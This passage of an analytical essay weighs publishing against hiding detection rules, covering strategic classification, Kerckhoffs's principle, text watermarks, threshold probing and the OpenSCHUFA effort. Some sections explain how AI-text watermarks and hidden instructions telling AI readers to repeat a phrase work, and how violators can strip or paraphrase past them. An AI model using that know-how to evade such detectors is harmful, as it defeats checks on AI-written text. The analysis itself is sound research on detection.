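Hiding the rule costs accuracy partly because the evaluator no longer knows how people will respond. If it knew that everyone would keep guessing 1.9, it could lower the threshold to 1.9. It would then wrongly pass only the people between −0.1 and 0, and its error would fall from 47.7% to 4.0%. Ghalme and colleagues prove more generally that an evaluator that can predict people's responses can learn a good rule without publishing it, but they consider such an evaluator less realistic than one that can't.

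### Simulated loan applicants

Ghalme and colleagues also used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending website. They chose six features that borrowers could change, including the amount requested and the number of credit inquiries, and used them to predict whether Prosper had graded each request B or better. A simple rule was right 84% of the time when no borrower changed anything. A robust rule did about as well when borrowers knew the rule and responded to it. Its accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower when borrowers had to guess the rule from a few decisions, and still about 4 points lower when each borrower had seen 4,096 decisions.

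The loan requests were real, but a computer model simulated how each borrower would change their features in response. The comparison also leaves out an option that many evaluators would consider, which is to use the simple rule and keep it secret. If secrecy really did stop people from responding, that rule would be right 84% of the time. When borrowers had seen few decisions, the robust rule did as badly as if nobody had responded, because it demands an effort that qualified borrowers either did not make or misdirected. The experiment is strong evidence against combining secrecy with a strict threshold, but weaker evidence against secrecy itself.

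An experiment by Ghalme and colleagues also suggests that secrecy treats people unequally. They let 994 users of Prosper, which once had a social network, learn from the loan decisions of their friends and friends' friends. One user would have received a loan by doing nothing. But because all except one of her contacts had been turned down, she misjudged the rule, changed her features and lost the loan. Among qualified borrowers who would have passed under a published rule, about half failed when they had few decisions to learn from.

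Real applicants might be more careful than the simulated ones, who aim exactly at the threshold they have guessed. If people in the one-feature example who guess 1.9 add a margin of up to 0.2, without spending more than 2 in total, the error drops from 47.7% to 0.6%. Only those who already score between 1.9 and 2, and see no need to do anything, still fail. The margin helped less with the loan data. Even when borrowers added the same 0.2, a tenth of what they were willing to spend, closing most of the gap took about 1,000 observed decisions. With six features, a borrower can move in the wrong direction, and moving further that way doesn't help.

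Subjects in general may not behave so precisely. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt point out in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* that perfectly informed, rational subjects would produce sudden jumps in the data that researchers often do not find. In the one-feature example, nearly half the population would end up with a score of exactly 2. If real people spread out more than this, publication will work less well than the model predicts, and a slightly wrong guess will do less harm.

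### Subjects who go by past rules

Evaluators revise their rules, and subjects often know the old ones. Universities, for instance, may publish the cut-off scores from previous years. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study an evaluator that judges one subject at a time, learns after each decision whether it was right, and can then change its rule. If the evaluator hides the current rule, subjects respond to a weighted average of the earlier ones:

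(h₁ + γh₂ + γ²h₃ + …) / (1 + γ + γ² + …)

h₁ is the most recent past rule, h₂ the one before it, and so on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how slowly subjects forget. They consider only h₁ when γ is close to 0 and give all past rules nearly equal weight when it is close to 1.

Four other quantities determine how many mistakes the evaluator makes in the worst case:

- N is the number of rules the evaluator is choosing from.
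- d, the Littlestone dimension of those rules, is the number of mistakes the best learning method would make in the worst case if subjects never changed their features.
- k_out is the largest number of different sets of features that one subject can present, including their own.
- k_in is the largest number of different starting points from which subjects can arrive at the same set of features.

If subjects know the current rule, the worst-case number of mistakes is proportional to k_out × d. If they go by past rules, Shao and colleagues prove that the evaluator can keep it to the order of whichever is smaller, N or

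k_in × k_out × ln(k_in × k_out) × d / (1 − γ)

Suppose that k_in, k_out and d are all 2, γ is 0.9, and N is large. Ignoring constant factors, the formula for a published rule gives 4 mistakes, and the formula for a hidden rule gives 111. The second figure is only an upper limit, so a hidden rule might lead to fewer mistakes. But Shao and colleagues also construct cases in which the evaluator cannot avoid making on the order of d / (1 − γ) mistakes, which is 20 here.

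The factor 1 / (1 − γ) arises because subjects remember past rules. When the evaluator switches to a better rule, subjects keep responding to the old ones for a while. With γ at 0.9 and a long history, the new rule takes seven rounds to outweigh all the earlier ones, and the evaluator can keep making the same mistake in the meantime. Shao and colleagues' method addresses this by changing the rule less often, after every 12 mistakes at the same γ.

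The factor k_in concerns what the evaluator can learn from its mistakes. Suppose three kinds of applicant can all present the same CV, and the evaluator wrongly rejects one kind. If applicants know that no CV within their reach will pass, they have no reason to alter theirs, so the evaluator sees which kind it rejected and can correct the rule. If they are guessing, all three kinds may present the same CV in the hope that it will pass, and the evaluator then learns that it made a mistake but not which kind it should have accepted.

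The evaluator may make even more mistakes if subjects experiment. When subjects follow either of two common learning methods, they sometimes try options that seem slightly worse, and the evaluator's mistakes can then grow without limit even if it has only two rules to choose from.

These results have a narrow scope. They concern the worst possible sequence of subjects, and an evaluator may make far fewer mistakes on an ordinary population. They cover deterministic methods, which an adversary can predict because they always choose the same rule after the same history. They also assume that one of the candidate rules would judge everybody correctly once everybody had responded to it. An evaluator that used that rule from the start and never changed it would make no mistakes in the long run under either policy, so in this model secrecy reduces accuracy for evaluators that are still searching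 for a good rule. Subjects also learn every old rule, so the evaluator is only delaying disclosure, unlike a tax office that has never published a formula.

### Revealing a random choice

An evaluator can make itself less predictable by choosing among several rules at random. In *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024) ask whether it should show subjects the chosen rule before they respond, or tell them only the probability of each rule. They assume an adversary picks the hardest subject for the evaluator in each round, and they compare the evaluator's performance with that of the best single rule in hindsight.

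In one of their constructions, each of N rules accepts a different set of features, and some subjects can switch to any of these sets at no cost. With 10 rules and a million decisions, an evaluator that reveals only the odds will make at least 500,000 mistakes on average, while the best single rule makes at most 100,000. If the evaluator instead draws a rule and shows it to the subject, a standard learning method keeps its excess over the best rule to the order of

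√(T × N × ln N)

where T is the number of decisions. In this example that is about 4,800.

This is compatible with Braverman and Garg's finding that tossing a coin after subjects have responded can improve accuracy, because their evaluator faces a fixed population. Ahmadi and colleagues show that when an adversary chooses who comes next, the evaluator can still make many mistakes even if its random rule gives nobody a reason to change their features.

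They explain that disclosure helps because the evaluator and its subjects are not complete opponents. The evaluator needs to hide its choice of rule from the adversary who selects the subjects, but it benefits from telling the subjects themselves because it can then predict what they will do. Some of their methods accept everyone at randomly chosen moments. Nobody has a reason to disguise anything then, so the evaluator sees people's true features and can work out how each of its other rules would have performed.

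A tax office would be unlikely to do the same, because it would have to accept every return for a day and then find out which ones were false. Taxpayers who expected the office to use the data against them next year would also have a reason to keep lying, whereas the subjects in the model care only about the current decision.

### Partial disclosure

Evaluators can also give true but incomplete information about their rule. For example, a technology company might tell job candidates that the interview will cover lists and binary trees. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) models this as an evaluator naming a set of possible rules that includes the real one. Subjects start with beliefs about which rule the evaluator uses, discard the rules that the statement excludes, and then weigh the chance of passing against the cost of changing their features.

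In one example, half the subjects score 0 and are unqualified, and half score 0.4 and are qualified. Subjects gain 1 from passing and lose 1 for each point they add to their score. The real threshold for passing is 0.5, but subjects think there is a 70% chance that it is 0.7, a 20% chance that it is 0.1 and a 10% chance that it is 0.5.

| What the evaluator says about the threshold | Unqualified subjects (score 0) | Qualified subjects (score 0.4) | Correct decisions |
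|---|---|---|---|
| It is 0.5 | Rise to 0.5 and pass | Rise to 0.5 and pass | 50% |
| Nothing | Rise to 0.7 and pass | Rise to 0.7 and pass | 50% |
| It is either 0.1 or 0.5 | Rise to 0.1 and fail | Rise to 0.5 and pass | 100% |

After the partial statement, subjects believe that the threshold is 0.1 with probability two-thirds and 0.5 with probability one-third. Someone who has moved from 0 to 0.1 could improve their chances by another third by going on to 0.5, but this would cost another 0.4. The statement works because qualified subjects start closer to 0.5, so someone at 0.4 can get the same improvement at a cost of only 0.1.

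An evaluator can sometimes judge everyone correctly by saying nothing about its rule. In another example, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 2, people at 1.9 or above are qualified, and the threshold is 2. If the evaluator publishes the threshold, everyone above 1 finds it worthwhile to reach it, and the evaluator is right about only 55% of subjects. If the evaluator stays silent and subjects believe there is a 90% chance that the threshold is 1.8 and a 10% chance that it is 2, only the qualified find it worthwhile to reach 2, and the evaluator makes no mistakes.

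In both examples the evaluator benefits because subjects wrongly believe the threshold is lower than it is. That would be hard to defend to someone who was rejected because of that belief. The evaluator must also know what subjects believe and choose its statement accordingly. Cohen and colleagues prove that finding the best statement is computationally hard for arbitrary beliefs, although they give an efficient method for when subjects consider all the candidate thresholds equally likely. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) extends the idea by having the evaluator choose the rule and the announced set of possible rules together to maximize accuracy.

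### Honest subjects and violators

Cohen and colleagues have one result that holds whatever subjects believe, as long as they consider the real rule possible. It applies when there is a single score and the threshold is at least as strict as the true dividing line between qualified and unqualified subjects. An evaluator that publishes the threshold then rejects as few qualified subjects (false positives) as it could with any statement about the rule. If it says nothing, it accepts no more unqualified subjects (misses) than if it had published the threshold.

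Both effects appear in the detector from the earlier numerical example, in which 100 of 10,000 subjects are violators and high scores are suspicious. Suppose again that subjects can lower their scores by up to 1.5. The evaluator might use a robust threshold of 0.5, which many honest subjects can meet only by lowering their scores, or the ordinary threshold of 2, which most honest subjects meet without trying. Assume that under the ordinary threshold, only violators lower their scores.

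| Threshold | Who responds | What they think it is | Honest subjects flagged | Violators missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Everyone | 0.5 (published) | 225 | 16 |
| 0.5 | Everyone | 0.6 | 3,054 | 1 |
| 0.5 | Everyone | 0.4 | 284 | 14 |
| 2 | Violators | 2 (published) | 225 | 69 |
| 2 | Violators | 2.1 | 225 | 16 |
| 2 | Violators | 1.9 | 225 | 66 |

With the robust threshold, hiding the rule can greatly reduce accuracy. If subjects guess 0.6, the evaluator catches 15 more violators but flags more than 2,800 additional honest people, and accuracy falls by 28 percentage points (the "price of opacity"). With the ordinary threshold, hiding the rule improves accuracy, because only violators can guess wrong. The evaluator gains more when violators think the threshold is more lenient than it is, because they do too little and get caught, while those who think it is stricter mostly escape anyway.

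Evaluators should therefore decide how strict to make the threshold and whether to disclose it at the same time. The worst policy is to set a strict threshold in anticipation of gaming and then hide it, since honest subjects will have to meet it too. An evaluator that sets a strict threshold for this reason should tell honest subjects what it is, and one that wants to keep its threshold secret should set it at a level honest people can meet without special effort.

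The strength of Ghalme and colleagues' argument depends on whether people adjust their behavior to suit the detector. Loan applicants expect to have to make a good impression. Most benefit claimants just report their circumstances and are unlikely to change them to suit a risk score, so the argument has little force there. It would have more force for a detector of machine-written text if honest authors began to rewrite their own sentences for fear of being accused.

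The price of opacity also counts every error equally. When only 1% of subjects are violators, it mostly reflects what happens to honest people, and an evaluator could miss every violator while misjudging just 1% of subjects. A benefits office may accept that weighting if a flag leads only to a letter asking for documents, but an airport looking for bombs would not. An evaluator in the airport's position should look at the false positive rate and the miss rate separately and decide how much weight to give each.

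The results of Shao and colleagues and Ahmadi and colleagues are also hard to apply to detection, because both groups assume that the evaluator finds out after every decision whether it was correct. A fraud office usually learns this only about the people it investigates. Without random audits like Cnaf's, an office could not use these learning methods as they stand, whether its rule was public or secret.

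Ghalme and colleagues hope that their findings will give firms a self-interested reason to publish their rules. This assumes that firms want accuracy most. An evaluator with failings to hide, of the kind Cofone and Strandburg warn about, might keep its rule secret even if publishing it would reduce its errors.

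## The argument for publishing the method and hiding a replaceable key

The two previous arguments are about hiding or publishing a detector's whole rule. Cryptographers split a cipher into a method, which they publish, and a key, which they keep secret. The classic statement of this idea is in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), where the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a cipher that a whole army could use. One, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not need secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Another is that correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like.

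The French army of the time used a codebook, which Kerckhoffs thought was vulnerable even if the clerks were honest, because many officers would need a copy and the enemy could capture one in any engagement. He recounts that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole General Suchet's cipher and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lerida. An army that loses its codebook has to compile and distribute another, which is more work than agreeing on a new key.

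Kerckhoffs also thought secrecy protected bad designs. He complained that French experts were recommending ciphers that a moderately experienced codebreaker could solve in under an hour. He wanted the army to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly. He also expected officers who had learned to break ciphers to make fewer mistakes that reveal keys.

Kerckhoffs agreed that it must be possible to change the key, but warned against counting on this in the middle of a long campaign. He was answering people who argued that a weak cipher would do because the army could keep changing the key. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, remark that people who cite Kerckhoffs' principle often forget the requirement that keys be replaceable. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, combines the principle with this requirement, advising that any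 security system keep its secrets to a minimum and make them easy to replace.

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the mathematician Claude Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the system. He admitted that codebreakers often don't know it, but he thought the assumption was safe and, in the long run, realistic, because the enemy will probably find out. He also explained that secrecy comes entirely from the other keys the sender might have used, so a system with only one possible key provides no secrecy.

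Having many keys is not enough. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, but Shannon estimated that about 30 letters of intercepted English would usually leave only one plausible solution, because some letters and combinations are much more common than others. Every message sent with the same key gives the codebreaker more text to analyze.

### Is a threshold a key?

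Like a key, a threshold is a secret number that the evaluator can change without redesigning the detector, but it has few usable values. In the numerical example, an evaluator who wants to flag fewer than 6.7% of honest subjects and miss fewer than 30.9% of violators must set the threshold between 1.5 and 2.5. A typical modern key is a string of 128 random binary digits, which has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, all equally good.

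A violator also doesn't need to know the exact threshold. Someone who thinks it is 1.9 when it is 2 will still escape, but a codebreaker who has 127 of a key's 128 digits right will usually still see gibberish. Each attempt also reveals more about a threshold than about a key. A wrong guess at a key rules out only that key, while a flag on a score of 2.2 rules out every threshold above 2.2. Someone who can choose which scores to submit can therefore find one threshold among 1,000 candidates in about ten attempts.

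The evaluator could try to make the threshold more like a key by drawing a new one between 1.5 and 2.5 for each file. If nobody is gaming the detector, this only slightly raises the false positive rate, from 2.3% to 2.7%, and the miss rate, from 15.9% to 16.8%. But if every violator lowers their score by 1.5 as a precaution, the detector still misses 68.4% of them, compared with 69.1% with a published threshold of 2.

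Weights are not much better as keys. An evaluator estimates them from data, so it can't replace them with random ones, and new estimates from similar data will be close to the old ones. So Cnaf could plausibly worry that variables from its 2014 model would help people understand a later one.

Some detectors contain something closer to a key. Cnaf's random audit is one example, since a claimant learns nothing about this year's draw from last year's, and an exam board's new questions are another. An evaluator can also hide a randomly drawn phrase in a document, with an instruction for any AI model that reads it to repeat the phrase. The machine learning conference ICML did this with pairs of phrases in 2026.

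| | Threshold | Hidden phrase | Fresh test questions | Watermark key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible values | Few usable ones | Millions, with pairs of phrases | As many as the writers can produce | About 10³⁸ |
| What one use reveals | Which side of the threshold a score is on | That document's phrase only | The questions in that test | A little, if outsiders can see results |
| One value for every case? | Usually | No | For everyone taking the same test | Usually |
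| Cost of replacement | Different error rates | Almost none | Writing and checking new questions | Low for new texts, but old texts still need the old key |

### How a text watermark uses a key

Of the detection methods, watermarking AI-written text most resembles cryptography. A language model writes one word at a time (strictly, one token, which may be part of a word). In one common design, the company running the model puts a secret key and the previous word into a formula that divides the vocabulary into a green half and a red half. The division changes with the previous word and looks random to anyone without the key. When several words would be suitable, the model favours the green ones. To check a text, the company repeats the divisions and counts the green words.

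In 200 words of unmarked text, about 100 will be green by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the company flags texts with 129 or more green words, it will wrongly flag fewer than 1 in 30,000 unmarked texts, provided the texts don't repeat the same phrases too often. A marked text might have 140 green words. The company can publish the method and even the threshold of 129, because people without the key can't tell which words are green. Publishing also helps honest authors, because anyone can calculate their risk of a false accusation without studying how they write.

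But teachers, editors and publishers will want to check texts themselves. If the company gives them software that contains the key, the key can leak, just as an army's widely distributed codebook can be captured. If it runs a public checking page instead, the key stays on its own computers, but a violator can paste in a text and keep changing a few words until the flag disappears. The results also reveal information about the key. When a text is right at the threshold, replacing one word and seeing whether the result changes can show which words are green.

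The company can limit the number of checks, or restrict them to people it trusts, but then fewer people can use the detector. After the company replaces a key, texts already in circulation still carry the old mark, so it has to test each suspicious text with every key it has ever used. With ten keys, the chance of wrongly flagging an unmarked text can be ten times as high as with one.

Another possible design uses a private key to mark texts and a public key to check them. This would prevent forgery, in which someone puts the mark on another person's writing to get them into trouble. But it would also let violators check texts as often as they liked.

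### When knowing the method is enough

The analogy with cryptography has a serious weakness. Someone who knows how a good cipher works is still very far from being able to break it. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) gives the example of RSA, a widely used encryption system whose security depends on a calculation that is easy in one direction and extremely difficult in the other. Anyone can study RSA, but they can't read the messages without the key. Most detectors, however, are easy to evade once someone knows how they work. The drug courier with the last-minute ticket, for example, can just book earlier.

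Even with a watermark, hiding the key adds only a little work for a violator. Suppose a violator wants to reduce the 140 green words in the example to 128. With the key, six replacements could be enough, because each can turn both the new word and the one after it red. A violator who doesn't have the key must replace words blindly. Each replacement then gives two words a new random colour, which removes 0.4 green words on average, so the violator needs about 30 replacements. That is about five times as much work, but a paraphrasing program can do it in seconds.

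Hidden phrases have a different problem, because the evaluator gives the subject the key inside the document. With 10,000 phrases to choose from, there are about 50 million possible pairs, so an honest reviewer is very unlikely to use both by accident and be falsely accused. But a dishonest reviewer who has read about the method can search the document for the hidden instruction and delete it, so detection still depends on violators being careless or uninformed.

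Fresh test questions come closer to leaving a real gap between knowing the method and beating it. A student who knows the syllabus but not the questions may find it easiest to pass by learning the subject. Random audits work similarly, because a claimant who can't predict them can avoid trouble by declaring everything correctly. In both cases, hiding the key makes honest behaviour the best option. An evaluator who wants to apply Kerckhoffs's principle should therefore ask what a violator would do with the full method and no key. If the violator could easily disguise the violation, hiding the key won't protect the detector.

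Swire recognises that the case for openness in cryptography depends on having a strong algorithm. If mathematicians found a fast way to factor very large numbers, he writes in a footnote, RSA would become weak. Hiding and deception would then matter more, he says, because no fundamentally strong method would be left. Many fraud detectors already lack a fundamentally strong method.

### Swire's model

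Swire, a law professor who had worked on encryption policy in the White House, wanted to explain why computer experts say that there is no security through obscurity while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. Cybersecurity Wiki's summary of *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* sets out the answer he reached in 2004. He asks how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, for example by teaching them to fix a weakness. This gives four cases:

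| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

The argument for disclosure is strongest for open-source software and weakest for the military. For information sharing, it depends on whether disclosure helps defenders more than attackers. Disclosure tends to help defenders more when there are many of them, when nobody can reach them without also reaching attackers, and when no central authority can order them to improve their defences. An army, by contrast, can warn its soldiers privately and tell them what to do.

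By this test, a benefits office looks more like an army than like an open-source project. It runs the only copy of its detector and can change it without telling anyone outside. But a company that sells plagiarism software to thousands of universities can hardly warn them all about a weakness without some students hearing of it.

Swire also considers how much attackers can learn over time. In an example from his 2001 draft, a pit covered with leaves may catch the first trespasser, but others will see what happened and walk around it. Secrecy is least useful when attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and share what they learn. A hacker who faces 12 routes into a program, 11 of them with traps that disable it, can buy more copies and try every route. A student with unlimited access to a plagiarism checker could also keep trying.

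A defender can respond by filling in old pits and digging new ones between attacks, which makes even a perfect map of the old ones useless. Replacing a key has the same effect. Swire contrasts pits with hidden cameras, which can record many intruders without being discovered. A fraud score that leads to a check weeks later has some of the same advantage, because the claimant can't tell what prompted the check.

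The security specialist Adam Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, objects that defenders will find it hard to estimate how much attackers learn, and will make bad decisions if they guess too low. He adds that attackers may need only enough information to get started, and that nobody knows how well they share it in private. Swire agrees that the estimate is often hard, and replies that if partial information is enough for attackers, there is less reason for secrecy. This is a good reason not to assume that a secret is safe because nobody has published it, but it doesn't help the evaluator much with a secret that violators haven't discovered.

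Swire also argues that openness, apart from its effect on attackers, makes a system's owner accountable, including for obeying the law. He expects government agencies to hide more than is good for society because they face no competition. So even where his model favours secrecy on security grounds, it doesn't show that an agency should have the final say.

### Anderson's equivalence result

Ross Anderson concludes in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (2005) that opening a system makes its flaws easier for attackers to find but, under ideal conditions, helps defenders equally. Under those conditions, the choice between publishing and secrecy seems not to matter.

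His argument starts from a model of software testing. Testers find the obvious flaws quickly and the obscure ones slowly, so after t hours of testing and repair, the rate at which further flaws appear is roughly

K / t

where K depends on the initial quality of the code. Take K to be 1. After 10,000 hours of testing with access to the source code, someone who also has the code will need about 10,000 more hours to find the next flaw.

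Now suppose the company hides the code from everyone, including its testers, and this makes flaws take five times as long to find. In 10,000 hours, the testers find only as many flaws as they would have found in 2,000 hours with the code. An attacker with the code could then find the next flaw in about 2,000 hours. Without it, the attacker needs five times as long, so the total is again about 10,000 hours, because the extra difficulty is offset by the flaws the testers missed.

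The result changes if the testers have the code and the attackers don't. The testers then do a full 10,000 hours of effective work, and the attacker needs about 50,000 hours. Anderson thinks a software company will soon lose most of this advantage, because tens of thousands of outside users, working without the code, end up doing far more testing than its staff. A fraud office has no comparable group of helpful outsiders, so under the model, it is better off giving full access to examiners it trusts and hiding the details from everyone else, as long as it employs good examiners and listens to them.

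Anderson's ideal conditions are that the system has many flaws, that they are independent and similar, that people find them at random, and that someone fixes each one as soon as it comes to light. He presents the theorem as a way to identify which departures from these conditions matter in a particular case. Several bear on detectors:

- Repairs take time. Anderson notes that most attacks on networks use flaws that are already public and for which a repair already exists. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* likewise finds that full public disclosure of software flaws speeds up attacks and spreads them more widely than limited disclosure does.
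- Flaws may be related. Banks used obscure processors to protect cash-machine PINs for about 20 years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.
- Attackers need only one flaw. If a system has a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours to find, an attacker will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of having found that particular flaw first.
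- Owners may not want to make repairs. Anderson's team once gave a company advance notice of a flaw, and the company spent the whole period arguing about which department was to blame.

The analogy between software and detection is weakest on the condition that flaws can be fixed. A programmer can usually repair a coding error once somebody points it out. But if fraudsters find that they can lower a risk score by changing a feature, the evaluator may have no better feature to replace it with. Publishing the detector then makes the weakness easier to find but no easier to repair, which helps attackers more than the evaluator. If the flaw is in the code, or a better source of data is available, outside critics can help as much as they do with software.

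### Secrecy and AI systems

*The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) applies lessons from computer security to the debate over openness at AI companies. It grants that hiding a well-built system may make it harder to attack, but warns against relying on secrecy as the main protection, because this gives the owner a false sense of security and keeps out people who could find mistakes.

One of its examples is the data that AOL, Netflix and others released in the belief that nobody could identify the people in it. Some experts had expressed doubts, but most organisations took the risk seriously only after researchers had identified real people. This suggests a practical benefit of publishing detection methods. An evaluator would find it harder to dismiss someone who has evaded its detector than a general warning that people might.

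Security researchers usually report a flaw privately, give the owner time to fix it, and only then publish. The paper calls for AI companies to develop similar arrangements, and criticizes the terms of service of many AI products for forbidding or discouraging the necessary research. It also recommends publishing a clear account of what a system does not protect against. For a watermark, that could mean stating how much rewriting it survives, so that a university knows how little it proves when a text isn't flagged.

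AI developers train and judge their systems by numerical metrics, which people can game once they know them. The paper concedes that it has no good analogue from security research for a system that becomes less useful simply because its owner has described it fully. This matters for detection because a detector's score is such a metric. The paper still sees important benefits in publishing metrics, since outsiders can't properly assess a system for bias without knowing what it optimises. But security's long experience with openness offers little guidance on how much accuracy the evaluator will lose by publishing them.

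## Whether hidden parameters stay hidden

Hiding parameters helps an evaluator only until violators discover them. Violators may probe, inferring a hidden rule from how it treats different inputs, or compare experiences with other subjects. An employee may leak the parameters, a court may order the evaluator to disclose them, or the evaluator's own published results may reveal enough to work them out. These routes can take anywhere from minutes to years, so how long a secret lasts depends on which ones are available.

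### Probing a threshold

Someone who can submit any score and see each result immediately can find a threshold among 1,000 possible values in about ten attempts, because each result can halve the remaining range. A finer scale adds little protection, since a million possible values would take only 20 attempts.

A plagiarism checker on a public website comes close to these conditions. A fraud office doesn't, because claimants rarely know their own scores and a flag can lead to an investigation. A prober who can afford only a few flags has to approach the threshold cautiously from the safe side, which takes many more attempts:

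| Flags the prober can afford | Attempts needed to find one threshold among 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 999 |
| 2 | 45 |
| 3 | 19 |
| No limit | 10 |

So in fraud detection, the consequences of a flag may protect a threshold better than anything the evaluator does to conceal it. But the table's figures are for one person working alone. Nine people who each test a different score at the same time can cut the range to a tenth in each round, leaving only one possible threshold after three rounds. If the evaluator makes decisions once a month, the group needs three months, compared with ten for one person.

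The evaluator can also make its answers less reliable. If each answer is wrong with probability e, the number of answers a prober needs is at least about

log₂(1000) / (1 − H(e)), where H(e) = −e log₂(e) − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

This comes to 19 if 10% of answers are wrong and 53 if 25% are wrong. That is a poor trade-off, because the evaluator would have to misjudge one honest subject in ten just to double the prober's work.

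Limits on the number of checks have a similar problem. A student needs about ten answers to find a threshold, while a teacher may have 200 essays to check, so a limit low enough to stop the student would make the service useless to the teacher. Verifying users' identities lets the evaluator give the teacher a higher limit, but it shuts out people who can't or won't identify themselves. Delaying the answers slows the prober without causing errors, but it also delays an honest author's chance to contest a flag, by a month if the answer takes a month.

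### Probing several features

Most detectors combine several features, and a prober may not know how to produce a particular score. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied how much protection this gives. Earlier work had assumed that the adversary knows the classifier perfectly, which they thought unrealistic. Their adversary starts with one example that the classifier flags and one that it doesn't, and can then submit other examples and see the result of each. A cost function a(x) measures how far an example x is from what the adversary would ideally use. A spammer, for instance, wants to keep the sales pitch. The adversary's problem is to

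minimise a(x) subject to c(x) = 0

where c(x) = 0 means that the classifier c does not flag x.

Lowd and Meek call a type of classifier learnable if the adversary can always solve this problem with a number of queries that grows polynomially, roughly as a fixed power of the number of features. If the 17 features in Cnaf's older model were all yes-or-no questions, trying every combination would take 131,072 queries, but a method whose queries grew as the square of the number of features would need about 289. Lowd and Meek found efficient methods for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features as Cnaf's does, and showed that the methods worked on real spam-filtering data.

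The adversary in this definition only has to find an undetected example close to the one it wanted to use; it doesn't have to recover the weights. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends the result to a wider family of classifiers, again with polynomially many queries and without reconstructing the boundary between flagged and unflagged examples. So even if nobody has worked out a detector's formula, an evaluator can't conclude from this that the detector is safe.

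These results assume that an adversary can make many queries. A spammer can send test messages to their own mailbox all day, but a benefit claimant has one file and may wait months for a decision.

### Reconstructing a secret credit score

People who can't choose the inputs to a scoring system can still pool their results. In early 2018, the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany and AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decisions, launched OpenSCHUFA to reconstruct the formula used by Schufa, Germany's best-known credit agency. According to Basic Thinking (2022), Schufa's official reason for keeping the formula secret was to prevent manipulation. Volunteers asked Schufa for their data and donated the reports they received. The project generated more than 30,000 requests to Schufa in ten months and collected more than 3,000 reports (Open Knowledge Foundation, 2018).

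AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box* recounts how journalists at Spiegel Online and Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed about 2,000 Schufa credit reports. They found people who had poor scores even though Schufa held no negative information about them, and a case in which two versions of the same score differed by up to 10%. Age, gender and frequent moves seemed to affect scores, but the journalists could not tell how much each factor counted or whether Schufa combined them, and they did not recover the formula.

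The volunteers did not know which facts counted toward the score, and Schufa used several formulas for different industries, each in more than one version. If the score had been a single weighted sum of 100 known facts, all visible in the reports, 101 suitable reports would have been enough to solve for the weights. The donors were also unrepresentative. The Open Knowledge Foundation had planned to recruit people from missing groups, but after the EU's data protection regulation took effect in May 2018, Schufa gave individuals much less data, and the project could no longer use new donations.

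A complicated formula can stay secret even after people share 3,000 results, at least when nobody can test it on invented borrowers. The case is weaker evidence that secrecy prevented manipulation, because the volunteers wanted the exact formula, whereas a borrower who wants a better score can already use the hint that frequent moves seem to lower it.

In 2022, Schufa itself published a simulator that covered 1,800 combinations of answers and showed how the main factors affect a score, but kept the formula secret. In March 2026, it introduced a new score and disclosed the whole calculation. *Neuer Schufa-Score ab 17. März 2026* describes this as partly a response to pressure from rulings by the EU's Court of Justice.

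The new SCHUFA score has 12 criteria, down from around 100. mobiFlip's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* lists the points for each, with maximums ranging from 264 for having no payment defaults to 19 for having paid off an instalment loan. The maximums add up to 999, the highest possible score, and the cut-offs between the classes (776, 709 and 642) are also public. Vogt (2026) reports in *SCHUFA-Geheimnis gelüftet* that people can now calculate their own scores, and that 83% stayed in the same class as under the old bank score.

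Outsiders therefore learned much more from Schufa's disclosure than from 3,000 donated reports. But Schufa disclosed a new formula, not the one OpenSCHUFA had studied, so outsiders can't use it to confirm what the volunteers suspected about the old one. An evaluator that expects the law to force disclosure can redesign its rule first, which it can't do when a violator discovers the rule by probing.

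The disclosure also did not cover everything. In September 2026, journalists at the broadcaster NDR and the Süddeutsche Zeitung found that Schufa had other scoring models alongside the public one, including a separate score for mortgages, according to Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*. Schufa rejected the criticism that it was less open than it claimed, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026). Legal pressure has also continued. Hartmann (2026), in *Schufa*, reported in October that Germany's Federal Court of Justice was hearing a case about the score.

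### Leaks

Insiders can leak a detector's parameters even if outsiders might never work them out. Suppose that 50 people know the parameters and that each has a 1% chance per year of leaking them, through carelessness or for money. If these chances are independent, the secret will last one year with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, and five years with probability 8%. If only five people know it, the five-year figure rises to 78%, but fewer people can then notice when the parameters are wrong.

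It isn't always clear whether a secret is out. In April 2026 a developer claimed to have reverse-engineered SynthID, Google's invisible watermark for AI-generated images, but Google denied that his tool could systematically remove the mark, according to Punto Informatico's *Il watermark AI di Google è stato violato?*

### Suspicious voters on a public leaderboard

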